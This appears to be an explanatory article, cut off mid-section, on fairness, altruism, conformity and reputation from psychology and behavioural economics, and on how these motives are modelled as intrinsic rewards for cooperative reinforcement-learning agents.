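# Social motives from psychology and behavioural economics in cooperative AI: fairness, altruism, reputation and social influence

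## Why people cooperate at a cost, and the terms needed to study it

A social motive is a reason for acting that concerns other people, such as a wish to help someone, to keep shares fair or to have a good reputation. Psychologists and economists have measured these motives since the middle of the twentieth century, often by watching what people do with small amounts of money in a laboratory. Computer scientists have since built them into artificial agents as part of cooperative AI, the study of how to make artificial agents that work well with each other and with people. They hope that a motive that leads people to cooperate might do the same for a machine, if someone can write it as a formula.

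The human research starts from the puzzle that many people give to strangers and contribute to common funds even in anonymous one-shot games, where nobody learns who did what and the players never meet again. Standard economic models assume a person who cares only about their own earnings. Such a person may still be generous when they expect to benefit, for example by getting a favor back or avoiding a bad reputation, but these games remove those reasons, so they would give nothing. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001), 44 Zurich students played a common-fund game once for real money and contributed a third of their tokens on average. They probably weren't confused about the rules, since all 44 had first answered ten control questions correctly.

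### Two social dilemmas

The common fund is an example of a social dilemma, which Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, defined by two conditions. Each person gets a higher payoff by defecting (acting for themselves) than by cooperating, no matter what the others do, but everyone gets less if all defect than if all cooperate. Researchers have since offered other definitions (Van Lange et al., 2013), but this one fits the two games worked through below, the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game.

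Dawes illustrates the idea with a shared pasture. Suppose it can feed ten bulls of 1,000 pounds each, but an eleventh would bring every animal down to 900 pounds. A herdsman who owns one bull and adds another then has 1,800 pounds of cattle, a gain of 800, while the herd as a whole loses 100 pounds. Every herdsman faces the same temptation, and if they all give in, the pasture is ruined.

The simplest social dilemma has only two players. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, and the RAND consultant Albert Tucker named it the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. A typical set of payoffs looks like this:

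| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for each |

Defecting gets you more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Game theorists call a choice like this a dominant strategy. The other player can reason in the same way, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

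The public goods game extends the problem to a group. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used, each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. All four decide at the same time. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who put in nothing. If gᵢ stands for the contribution of player i, that player earns:

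payoffᵢ = 20 − gᵢ + 0.4 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)

A player who contributes one token gives up 1 and gets 0.4 back, losing 0.6 whatever the others contribute. But the group as a whole receives 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 from that token, a net gain of 0.6. The game is a social dilemma whenever a token returns less than 1 to the contributor and more than 1 to the group. The table shows what happens when each player contributes either everything or nothing.

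| Players who contribute all 20 | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 80 |
| One | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Three | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| All four | 32 | – | 128 |

The player who earns 44 while the other three pay for the project is a free rider. Moving from the last row to the third lowers the group's total earnings by 12 tokens and raises the free rider's by 12.

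Repeating the game does not change the prediction, as long as the players know when it will end. A self-interested player contributes nothing in the tenth and last round, because no later round can reward a contribution. Everyone can foresee this, so contributing in the ninth round cannot affect what happens in the tenth, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Real people may not reason this far, and they may hope to benefit from a good reputation, so Fehr and Gächter took precautions. In some sessions they reshuffled 24 participants into new groups of four every round. Where groups stayed together and members could see individual contributions, the computer listed the other members in random order, so that nobody could follow one person's record from round to round. Under these conditions, it is hard to explain a contribution as an attempt to earn later rewards.

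### Three games about giving

People who contribute to a common project may want to help the others, or may only want to do their fair share if the others do theirs. In *Economic Games*, a guide for experimenters, Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) recommend combining different games to separate such motives, because a single choice in one game rarely identifies the motive behind it. Three games are common in this research.

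In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say in the decision.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Both players receive the proposed shares if the second player accepts, and nothing otherwise.

In the trust game, the first player sends any part of a sum of money to the second player, and the experimenter multiplies that amount, usually by three. The second player then decides how much to send back, if anything.

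If players acted only in their own interest, the dictator would keep everything. In the ultimatum game, the second player would accept any offer above zero, because any amount is better than nothing, so the first player would offer the smallest amount possible. In the trust game, the second player would return nothing, and the first player, expecting this, would send nothing. The pair would then miss a chance to increase their total. In the 1995 experiment by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe, summarized in EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, both players started with $10 and the experimenters tripled any amount sent, so a first player who sent the full $10 would have raised the pair's total from $20 to $40.

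Comparing games helps separate motives because the games differ in what the second player can do. A generous offer in the ultimatum game may reflect kindness or fear of rejection. In the dictator game, the second player cannot reject the offer, so fear of rejection cannot explain generosity.

### Payoffs and preferences

These predictions concern players who want only money, so they do not show that cooperating is irrational. Thielmann and colleagues explain that in game theory, players are rational if they can rank the possible outcomes and act on that ranking, and they can rank a stranger's gain above their own. Dawes similarly separates payoffs, which the rules of the situation determine, from utilities, which reflect everything a person cares about. Dawes suggests that few people would choose $500 for themselves and nothing for a friend over $498 each. A preference that depends on what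 other people receive is called a social preference.

Social preferences can remove a dilemma without changing the payoffs. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma above cares about the other's payoff as much as their own, and so tries to maximize the sum. Cooperation is then the dominant strategy, because it is worth more than defection against both a cooperator (3 + 3 = 6 versus 5 + 0 = 5) and a defector (0 + 5 = 5 versus 1 + 1 = 2).

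If someone chooses the smaller payoff, then by definition some other utility must have outweighed it, so this explanation risks being circular and explains very little. Dawes accepts this and concludes that researchers need to find out what the other utilities are and how they encourage cooperation. Dawes also sets aside the old question of whether helping is "ultimately selfish", for instance because the helper hopes for heaven. Altruism in this sense means raising someone else's welfare at a cost to oneself, and people can agree that it happens while disagreeing about whether the motive is selfless.

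### How learning agents work

In reinforcement learning, the reward plays the role of utility for an artificial agent. The agent is a computer program that learns by trial and error, without being shown the right moves. After each step it receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result, and it gradually shifts toward behavior that brings higher rewards.

A simulated world called Clean Up makes the vocabulary easier to follow. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. Five players move around a small two-dimensional map with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. They earn one point for each apple they collect. Pollution builds up in the river, and the dirtier the river gets, the more slowly apples grow, until they stop growing. Players can clean the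 river, but they have to leave the orchard to do so.

The *state* is the full situation at one moment, here the positions of the players, the apples and the pollution. An *action* is a single move, such as a step to the left. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each possible action in each state. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after an action, here 1 for an apple.

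An agent that looked only at the next reward would never walk to the river. Reinforcement learning therefore aims at the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula, which in slightly shortened notation is:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + … ]

Here π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over all chance outcomes. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. Hughes and colleagues use 0.99, so an apple 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of an apple now. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts it to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely.

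A Markov game is the mathematical framework for several agents acting in the same world. At each step, every player receives its own observation, which may show only part of the state, and picks an action. The state then changes based on all the players' actions and partly on chance, and each player receives its own reward. A Markov game with only one player is ordinary reinforcement learning, and one with a single state and a single step reduces to a payoff table like that of the prisoner's dilemma.

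In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in such a game at once. The simplest form is independent learning, in which each agent has its own network, learns from its own experience, and tries to increase only its own return. Learning is harder than for a single agent because the other agents keep changing too, so a policy that once earned many apples may earn few after the others adapt to it.

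Clean Up is a sequential social dilemma, which is a social dilemma that plays out over many steps. An agent contributes through a whole sequence of actions rather than a single one, and has to learn to walk to the river, aim its cleaning tool and keep cleaning for a while. The benefit comes later and goes to everyone in the orchard. Researchers usually judge a group by its collective return, which is the total reward that all agents earn in an episode (one complete run of the game), however it is divided among them.

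### Intrinsic reward and intrinsic motivation

Hughes and colleagues cite many studies in which agents that learned only from their own rewards failed to cooperate in social dilemmas unless researchers modified them in some way. One common modification is to change what the agent tries to maximize:

total reward = extrinsic reward + intrinsic reward

The extrinsic reward comes from the task itself, such as the points for apples. The intrinsic reward is a term the designer adds. The players in the earlier example who cared equally about both payoffs fit this form, with their own payoff as the extrinsic reward and the other player's payoff as the intrinsic one. But intrinsic rewards do not have to be social. Many of those that Yu and colleagues survey encourage exploration, for example by giving an agent a bonus for reaching states it has rarely visited.

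Yu and colleagues write the total reward as a weighted average, λ × intrinsic + (1 − λ) × extrinsic, where λ lies between 0 and 1. If λ is below 1, this is equivalent to the extrinsic reward plus λ / (1 − λ) times the intrinsic reward, because dividing every reward by the same positive number, 1 − λ, does not change which policy is best.

The word "intrinsic" comes from psychology, where it has a narrower meaning. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, define intrinsic motivation as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". A student who does homework out of curiosity is intrinsically motivated. The motivation is extrinsic if the student does it to please a teacher, or finds it dull but values it as preparation for a career.

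Hughes and colleagues write that "intrinsic motivation" in machine learning normally covers "any interpretable term added to a reward function". They add that such a term is mathematically the same as shaping, the older practice of adjusting a reward to steer what an agent learns. The two differ in interpretation, since researchers think of an intrinsic motivation as part of the agent, not its surroundings.

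Ryan and Deci's definition concerns why a person does something, while the machine-learning definition concerns where part of a reward comes from. The difference matters when researchers cite the psychology to support a design. It is clearer to keep "intrinsic motivation" for the psychologists' concept and to call the reward a designer adds an "intrinsic reward".

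## Acting without a reward: experiments from 1950 onwards

In the first half of the twentieth century, the leading psychological theories explained behavior through rewards. Behaviorists studied how external rewards and punishments make an action more or less likely, mostly in rats and pigeons. Drive theory, which the American psychologist Clark Hull set out in 1943, added that rewards are things that meet a bodily need, such as food, water, sex or relief from pain. But animals also play and explore without a reward, which neither theory could explain well, as Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico recount in *Beyond Reinforcement*.

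Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys repeatedly took apart a mechanical puzzle held shut by a pin, a hook and a hasp, and got better with practice, even though opening it brought no food or other reward. Harry Harlow also observed that introducing food could disrupt this kind of activity instead of encouraging it. A behaviorist could reply that the monkeys must have been rewarded for handling objects earlier in their lives, which is hard to rule out or test.

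Other psychologists proposed that such activities meet psychological needs. Robert White argued in 1959 that people and animals need to have an effect on their surroundings. Richard de Charms added in 1968 that people want to feel like the "origin" of their actions rather than a "pawn" that others push around. He suspected that a reward could make a person feel like a pawn, and so spoil an activity they used to enjoy.

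### Paying students to solve puzzles

Edward Deci tested this idea in his doctoral dissertation and published the results as *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). The theories of the time implied that people paid for something they already liked doing would do more of it while the money lasted, then return to their old level. Deci predicted that they would end up below that level.

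In the first experiment, 24 undergraduates came to the laboratory for three sessions on different days. They tried to copy shapes from drawings using Soma pieces, which are blocks that fit together into many three-dimensional shapes. In the second session, Deci offered half the students, the experimental group, $1 for each puzzle they solved. In the third session, he told them there was no money left to pay them again. The control group did the same puzzles and never heard about any payment.

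Deci needed to measure interest without relying on what people said about themselves. In the middle of each session, the experimenter made an excuse to leave the room for eight minutes and told the student to do whatever they liked. More puzzles and some magazines were on the table. The experimenter secretly watched and timed how long the student kept working on the puzzles. Psychologists call this the free-choice measure, and most later experiments on the subject have used some form of it.

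Zviran's *Monetary Reward Damages Intrinsic Drive*, a consultancy's summary of the experiment, gives rounded averages. In the first session, both groups spent about three and a half to four of the eight minutes on the puzzles. In the second, the paid students spent about five minutes. In the third, they spent less time than in the first, while the control group's time changed less. The difference between the groups was only marginally significant, so chance could plausibly have produced it.

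The second experiment took place at a college newspaper, where eight students wrote headlines in two teams of four. For three weeks Deci paid one team 50 cents per headline. After the payments stopped, the unpaid team kept getting faster, while the paid team barely improved. Deci took speed as a sign of motivation. The third experiment repeated the first with 24 more students, but with praise instead of money, for example by telling students who had solved a puzzle that many others had not finished it. Time spent on the puzzles fell in the control group but held steady among the students who received praise.

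These results are weak evidence by themselves. Calder and Staw (1973), in *The Interaction of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, pointed out that the paid students had worked harder on the puzzles in the second session, so they may have been tired of them by the third. The paid students also rated the puzzles as enjoyable as the control group did, which is odd if they had lost interest. Calder and Staw dismissed the newspaper experiment because it was tiny, half of the unpaid team dropped out, and it is unclear how the speed of writing headlines relates to enjoying it. They also noted an awkward result in a follow-up study by Deci. Students paid before the free-choice period instead of after it spent more time on the puzzles, although the payment should have been fresh in their minds.

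Ryan and colleagues concede that a leading journal would probably reject Deci's 1971 paper today, even though Ryan developed Deci's theory with him. They think the paper's value lay in the free-choice measure and the question it raised.

### Children who drew for an award

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett came closer to isolating the effect in 1973, working with young children who enjoyed drawing with magic markers. Some agreed to draw for a "Good Player Award", a card with a gold star and a red ribbon. Others received the same award as a surprise after drawing, and a third group received nothing. Days later, the researchers put the markers out during free play and recorded how much each child used them.

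The children who had expected the award drew the least and those who had received it as a surprise drew the most, with the unrewarded children in between. Both rewarded groups had received the same award, so the difference between them came from knowing about it in advance. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett explained this with the overjustification hypothesis. A child who draws both for fun and for an award has more reasons than necessary, and may conclude that the award was the real reason. Without an award, the child then has little reason to draw.

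Calder and Staw suggested another explanation, that the children were reacting to the offer itself. An adult who offers a prize for drawing may seem to be bribing the child or hinting that drawing isn't much fun. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because both predict less drawing afterwards. The difference matters more when the incentive comes from someone with a stake in the outcome, such as an employer or a government, because people then have good reason to ask what the offer means.

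### The dispute over undermining

Dozens of similar experiments followed. In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled 96 experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce intrinsic motivation. They found a negative effect only when people expected a tangible reward simply for doing a task, and they considered that effect minimal. Two years later, Cameron and Robert Eisenberger called the harm from rewards a myth.

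Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan answered in 1999 with a meta-analysis of 128 experiments. They reported that their opponents had entered some numbers wrongly and misclassified some studies. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), they called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed and its conclusions incorrect. Cameron and colleagues still disagreed, and their own 2001 meta-analysis found that rewards for performing well either raised intrinsic motivation or made no difference.

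Both sides had a theory to defend, so a later meta-analysis is useful. *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023) combined 142 randomized laboratory experiments. The table compares its free-choice results with those from 1999. The values are *d*, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups in standard deviations. A negative value means that rewarded people spent less time on the activity than unrewarded people once the reward was gone.

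| What people received | 1999 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for working on the task | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| A reward for completing the task | −0.36 | −0.48 |
| A reward for performing well | −0.28 | −0.24 |
| Positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.33 |

A *d* of −0.40 is a moderate effect. If the times follow a bell curve, it puts the average rewarded person at about the 34th percentile of the unrewarded group. Lehtivuori found no significant effect for rewards that came as a surprise (−0.04) or did not depend on doing the task (+0.10). Deci's side had predicted both exceptions, and the surprise result fits what Lepper, Greene and Nisbett saw in the children. Lehtivuori included only published articles, and journals tend to prefer striking results, so the true effects may be smaller.

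The results are less clear when researchers ask people how interesting they found the task. Lehtivuori found that rewards for working on a task slightly reduced reported interest (−0.16), while rewards for performing well slightly increased it (+0.11). It is therefore still unclear why Deci's students played less but reported the same enjoyment. People may be unable to report their own interest very accurately, or the free-choice measure may partly reflect something else, such as disappointment when a payment ends.

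In a 2010 brain-imaging experiment, Kou Murayama and colleagues had people in Japan play a game of stopping a stopwatch at the right moment. One group expected money for each success, while the other received a comparable sum as a surprise. In a second session without rewards, the first group showed less activity in the brain's reward network than the other group, and they played less in their free time. The size of the payment can't explain this, since both groups received similar amounts. Disappointment at no longer being paid still could, because only the first group had got used to playing for money.

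The evidence is thinner outside the laboratory. In 42 samples of workers, Lehtivuori found practically no relationship between performance pay and interest in the work (a correlation of 0.05). The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10) where workers saw the pay mainly as a means of control. These correlations don't show what the pay caused. The effect may also not extend to everyone. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, an article on the treatment of autism and related conditions, cites a review of 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities that found an average effect indistinguishable from zero.

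Rewards can still improve performance while they last, as individual incentives clearly did in a meta-analysis of 116 studies cited in *Is self-determination good for your effectiveness?* Deci never disputed this, since the prediction was about what happens after the reward ends. *The role of rewards in motivation*, a review of the debate by Bardach and Murayama (2025), cites experiments by Indranil Goswami and Oleg Urminsky in which the gain during the reward far outweighed the loss after it. Bardach and Murayama suggest that rewards can help people start an activity that doesn't interest them, because they may discover that they like it, but can hinder people who are already interested.

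### Three needs, one of them social

Deci and Ryan built these findings into self-determination theory, which holds that people have three basic psychological needs. *Competence* is feeling effective and able to use and develop one's abilities. *Autonomy* is feeling that one's actions come from oneself or fit one's own values. *Relatedness* is feeling connected to others, caring for them and being cared for in return. In *Self-Determination Theory*, Ryan and Deci (2017) treat these needs as universal and compare them to nutrients because people do not thrive without them.

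The first two needs explain the pattern in the table. According to the theory, every reward has a controlling side and an informational side. A student who is paid a dollar per puzzle mainly feels controlled, and this loss of autonomy reduces their interest in the puzzle. A student who is praised for a difficult solution mainly learns that they are good at puzzles, which makes them feel more competent. The same praise can have the opposite effect if the student hears it as pressure, so the effect of a reward depends on how the person interprets it.

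Relatedness, which means caring for others and being cared for by them, takes at least two people, whereas a student can feel competent and autonomous alone with a puzzle. *Intrinsic Motivation*, an overview on the theory's website, notes that rewards affect motivation through autonomy and competence, and only sometimes through relatedness. Relatedness also differs from a social preference, since someone who gives money to a stranger in an anonymous game does not obviously gain a relationship.

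Psychologists do not count every motive that comes from inside a person as intrinsic. Someone who cleans up a park out of pride or to avoid feeling ashamed is extrinsically motivated, because the feeling is a separate result of the action. Many motives for cooperation are probably of this kind. Researchers therefore could not use experiments with puzzles and drawing to settle how rewards affect helping and fairness, and had to test that separately.

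### Rewarding toddlers and fining parents

Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello studied helping in toddlers in 2008. Ryan and colleagues report that 20-month-old children who saw an adult drop something or fail to reach it tried to help nearly 90% of the time. Warneken and Tomasello then divided the children into three groups. When a child helped, the adult did not react in the first group, and thanked and praised the child in the second. Children in the third group received a cube that worked a jingling toy and were told, "for this, you get a cube".

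Later the children had more chances to help, and those who had received cubes helped less than the others. This is the same pattern as with the markers, but for an action that benefits somebody else. It suggests that the toddlers had not been helping in order to get something. It doesn't show that they were selfless, because they may have enjoyed the activity itself, as other children enjoy drawing.

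In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found a stronger effect among adults. They studied ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3 at the time, for parents who came more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

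More parents came late after the fine was introduced, even though it should have made lateness less attractive. Late pickups eventually roughly doubled, and they stayed at that level after the centers dropped the fine about three months later. Behavior got worse while the incentive was still in force, unlike in Deci's experiment, where the incentive worked until it ended. Economists call this crowding out, meaning that an incentive weakens a motive people already had.

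Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. The first is that the fine changed what lateness meant. Before the fine, a late parent was taking advantage of a teacher's kindness, and most parents felt bad about that. Afterwards, they were buying extra time at a low price and had no reason to feel guilty. The second is that parents may have worried that a center would respond to repeated lateness with something serious, such as expelling the child, and took the small fine as a sign that it would not. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and either could explain why parents kept coming late after the fine was removed.

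### Why incentives and social motives may not add up

Economists often assume that incentives and social motives are additive. A person's reason to help is then a payment plus a social motive, minus the cost of helping, and the payment does not change the social motive. Learning agents with both extrinsic and intrinsic rewards usually add them in the same way. Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polania-Reyes examined whether the assumption holds for people in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012).

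In an invented example, a resident is deciding whether to spend a morning cleaning a shared courtyard. The effort counts 5 points against helping, and the wish to help the neighbors counts 6 points in favor, so without pay the resident comes out 1 point ahead and helps. The building's manager then offers money. The middle column of the table assumes that the payment adds to the wish to help. The right-hand column assumes that any payment, however small, cuts the wish to help from 6 points to 3.

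| Payment | Net value if the motives add up | Net value if any payment halves the wish to help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 + 0 − 5 = 1 | 6 + 0 − 5 = 1 |
| 1 | 6 + 1 − 5 = 2 | 3 + 1 − 5 = −1 |
| 3 | 6 + 3 − 5 = 4 | 3 + 3 − 5 = 1 |
| 5 | 6 + 5 − 5 = 6 | 3 + 5 − 5 = 3 |

If the motives add up, every payment makes helping more attractive. If payment instead weakens the wish to help, a payment of 1 point stops the resident from helping, and the manager has to pay 3 points to make helping as attractive as it was without payment. If the manager then stops paying and the wish to help does not recover, the resident is left with 3 − 5 = −2 and stays at home. The parents in Haifa behaved similarly during the fine and after it ended.

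Bowles and Polania-Reyes call this categorical crowding out, because the mere presence of an incentive causes it. They distinguish it from marginal crowding out, in which the effect grows with the size of the incentive. Suppose each point of payment reduced the resident's wish to help by half a point. The net value would then be 1 + 0.5 × payment. Paying would still work, but only half as well as the manager expected. Someone who checked only whether people helped more after the offer would miss this loss.

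In the fifty experiments that Bowles and Polania-Reyes surveyed, incentives and social motives often failed to add up. Crowding out was the more common result, but in some cases an incentive strengthened the social motive, which they call crowding in. So there is no general rule that paying people makes them selfish. What an incentive does depends on how it works on people's motives, and the survey describes four ways:

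- It can give people information about the person who introduced it, for instance that this person distrusts them.
- It can suggest what kind of situation they are in, and so which behavior is appropriate. A price, for example, suggests a purchase.
- It can make them feel controlled, as self-determination theory predicts.
- It can change which preferences they learn over time.

The first two suggest that the same payment could have opposite effects depending on who offers it and how they explain it. If the parents in Haifa had voted for the fine themselves, to thank teachers for staying late, they might have understood it very differently.

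## Conformity and reputation: experiments from 1951 onwards

People also learn from each other what a situation calls for. Someone who sees the neighbors sweeping a shared courtyard may join in because sweeping seems to be the right thing to do there, or because the neighbors would notice if they didn't. Psychologists use the term "social influence" for changes in a person's behavior caused by others. (The influence reward that researchers later built into learning agents instead rewards an agent for the change it causes in others.) A person's reputation is what others know or believe about their past behavior and use to decide how to act. Both social influence and reputation can lead people to make sacrifices to cooperate, but the best-known experiments on social influence used a task in which nobody's money or welfare was at stake.

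### One student against the whole group

The American psychologist Solomon Asch first published results from his conformity experiments in 1951. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes a series with 123 male college students. Each student joined a group of six to eight accomplices posing as volunteers. The experimenter held up one card with a single line and another with three lines, and everyone said aloud which of the three matched the first. On 12 of the 18 trials, the accomplices all gave the same wrong answer, and the student, who sat near the end of the row, heard most of them before speaking. The task was easy, since people judging alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time.

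The students went along with the wrong answer on 36.8% of these 12 trials. About a quarter of them never did, while a few did nearly every time. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), a critique of how psychologists retell their classic studies, points out that most of the answers were independent, though textbooks often cite the experiment as proof that people follow the crowd.

Asch also varied the number of accomplices. The pressure rose steeply up to three opponents and hardly changed after that.

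| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers** | 3.6% | 13.6% | 31.8% | 35.1% | 37.1% | 31.2% |

A single ally mattered more than the size of the majority. When one other person in the room gave correct answers, students made only a quarter as many errors. In one version, errors fell to 9% even though the dissenter always chose a line that was further off than the majority's. It seems to have been easier for students to disagree once somebody else had. When a partner who had answered correctly for six trials joined the majority, errors rose to about the level of students who had never had a partner. They rose less if the partner left the room for an appointment instead.

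In interviews afterwards, some students who had gone along with the group said they had decided they were wrong. Others had not wanted to spoil the results, or thought their eyesight or judgment was defective and tried to hide it. Several suspected that the rest of the group were just copying the first speaker, but went along anyway. So the same wrong answer could come from a change of mind or from a wish not to stand out.

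### Information and approval

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) gave these two reasons the names psychologists still use. Informational influence means accepting what others say as evidence about reality. Normative influence means conforming to what others expect, for instance to avoid ridicule. The two often occur together, but a person can say what the group wants to hear without believing it, or believe an opponent they have no wish to please.

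To separate them, Deutsch and Gerard repeated the line experiment with 101 students in New York and changed who could see the answers. In the anonymous version, students sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, and lights on a panel supposedly showed what three other people had answered. Each student faced 24 trials on which the others were wrong. The table gives the average number of times students gave the same wrong answer as the others.

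| Situation | Errors out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.1 |
| Anonymous | 5.9 |
| Anonymous, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.5 |
| Anonymous, after writing down their own answer and before erasing it | 3.9 |
| Anonymous, after writing down their own answer on paper | 1.4 |

Errors fell only slightly when the students could not see each other, which suggests that much of the influence was informational. The comparison probably understates normative influence, because many students had not realized that their answers were anonymous.

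The prize had a much larger effect. Deutsch and Gerard told some students that the five most accurate of twenty groups would win theater tickets. Errors doubled, even though the prize gave everyone a reason to be accurate. Seven of the fifteen students in these groups mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, which nobody did in the groups without a prize. They apparently showed their loyalty by agreeing with their teammates, although this made the team less likely to win.

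Students who had written down their own answer first were much harder to sway, even when they knew that nobody else would read it. Deutsch and Gerard explained this as normative influence from oneself, which needs no audience. People have expectations of their own conduct and feel guilty or anxious when they fall short of them.

### How well the result has held up

Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 experiments of this type from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants. On average, people gave the majority's wrong answer 29% of the time. In the experiments that copied Asch's procedure most closely, the figure was 25%, so his own result was higher than usual. His result also seems to have depended partly on when and where he worked, because conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s and was higher in countries where people put more weight on the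 group relative to the individual.

Bond and Smith also expected less conformity when the majority could not learn the participant's answer, but found no significant difference. This is only weak evidence against the view that people conform mainly to avoid disapproval, because just 14 of the experiments kept the answer from the majority.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, ran the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern, each facing five accomplices. The error rate was 33% without payment and 25% in a second group that received one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Some people evidently conformed because a wrong answer cost them nothing, but a franc is a small sum, and it is not known how many would resist the group for a larger one.

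The same people then answered five yes-or-no questions about politics after hearing the accomplices' answers. When the accomplices said that trade unions should have more power, 72% agreed, compared with 29% when the accomplices said the opposite. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader present this as very close to the result for lines, but the error rate for lines compares people under pressure with people answering alone, who make almost no mistakes, while the 38 points separate two groups under pressure in opposite directions. If the pressure was equally strong in both directions, it changed the answers of about 19% of people in each group.

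### Giving more when others give more

In a social dilemma, following others can cost money. Fischbacher and colleagues measured how far people follow others in a one-shot public goods game in Zurich. They used the strategy method, in which people say in advance what they would do in every possible situation.

Each of the 44 students first chose a contribution between 0 and 20 tokens. They then filled in a table with 21 rows, stating how much they would give for each average contribution, from 0 to 20 tokens, by the other three members of their group. A die roll then picked one member of each group. The other three gave the amount they had first chosen, and the picked member gave the amount in the matching row of the table. For example, if the other three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, their average was 6, and a picked member who had written 5 in that row gave 5. Any row could count, so students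 had reason to fill in all of them honestly.

A self-interested player would write 0 in every row, and 13 students (30%) did. Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more the more the others gave. Another six (14%) roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less and less, and the remaining three showed other patterns. Most conditional cooperators gave a little less than the others' average. Only four matched it exactly in every row, and 12% of conditional cooperators' entries were above it.

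The students' motive is less clear than their behavior. Nobody could reward or blame them later, so other people's disapproval is an unlikely reason. Simple altruism doesn't fit well either. As *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* explains, someone who gives out of altruism, or for the pleasure of giving, should give the same amount in this game whatever the others do. A dislike of unequal outcomes or a wish to return kindness would fit better. Students may also have inferred from the others' contributions what a decent person gives, which would be a form of social influence.

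The tables also suggest why contributions fall in almost every public goods game that lasts several rounds. In an invented example, three conditional cooperators each start by giving 10 tokens, and a fourth player always gives nothing. Each cooperator sees the other three give 6.7 on average and matches that in the next round. The average they see then falls to 4.4, 3.0 and 2.0 over the next three rounds. One free rider is enough to pull down everyone else's contributions, even though the other three match the average exactly. Contributions would also fall without a free rider if everyone gave slightly less than the average. Fischbacher and colleagues called this explanation tentative because it assumes that people's tables stay the same as they gain experience.

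Conditional cooperators would do better if they could identify free riders before deciding what to give. A record of how people had treated others would let them do that.

### Helping those who have helped others

When two people meet often, each can return the other's favors, which biologists call direct reciprocity. In indirect reciprocity, the return comes from a third person who knows about the favor. The biologist Richard Alexander argued in the 1980s that human moral systems rest on indirect reciprocity. According to MaxPlanckResearch (2008), the magazine of Germany's Max Planck Society, there was no scientific proof that it could work among egoists until Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modeled it in the late 1990s.

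*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) simulates repeated encounters between a donor and a recipient picked at random. The donor can give the recipient a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c* to itself. Every player has an image score that starts at 0, rises by 1 when they help and falls by 1 when they refuse. A player's strategy is a number *k*, and they help anyone whose score is at least *k*, so players with a very low *k* help everybody and those with a very high *k* help nobody. At the end of each generation, players leave offspring with the same strategy in proportion to what they earned.

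In one simulation with 100 players, a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.1, each player took part in only 2.5 interactions on average, so players almost never received help from someone they had helped. After 166 generations, everyone had *k* = 0, meaning they helped newcomers and anyone with a positive score but refused players who had turned down others more often than they had helped.

A simpler version of the model shows how much players need to know. Suppose there are only two kinds of record: good if a player helped the last time they were a donor, and bad if they refused. Nearly everyone is a discriminator, who refuses players known to have a bad record and helps everyone else. A donor knows the recipient's record with probability *q*. Now compare a discriminator with a lone defector, who never helps, over one turn as donor and one as recipient:

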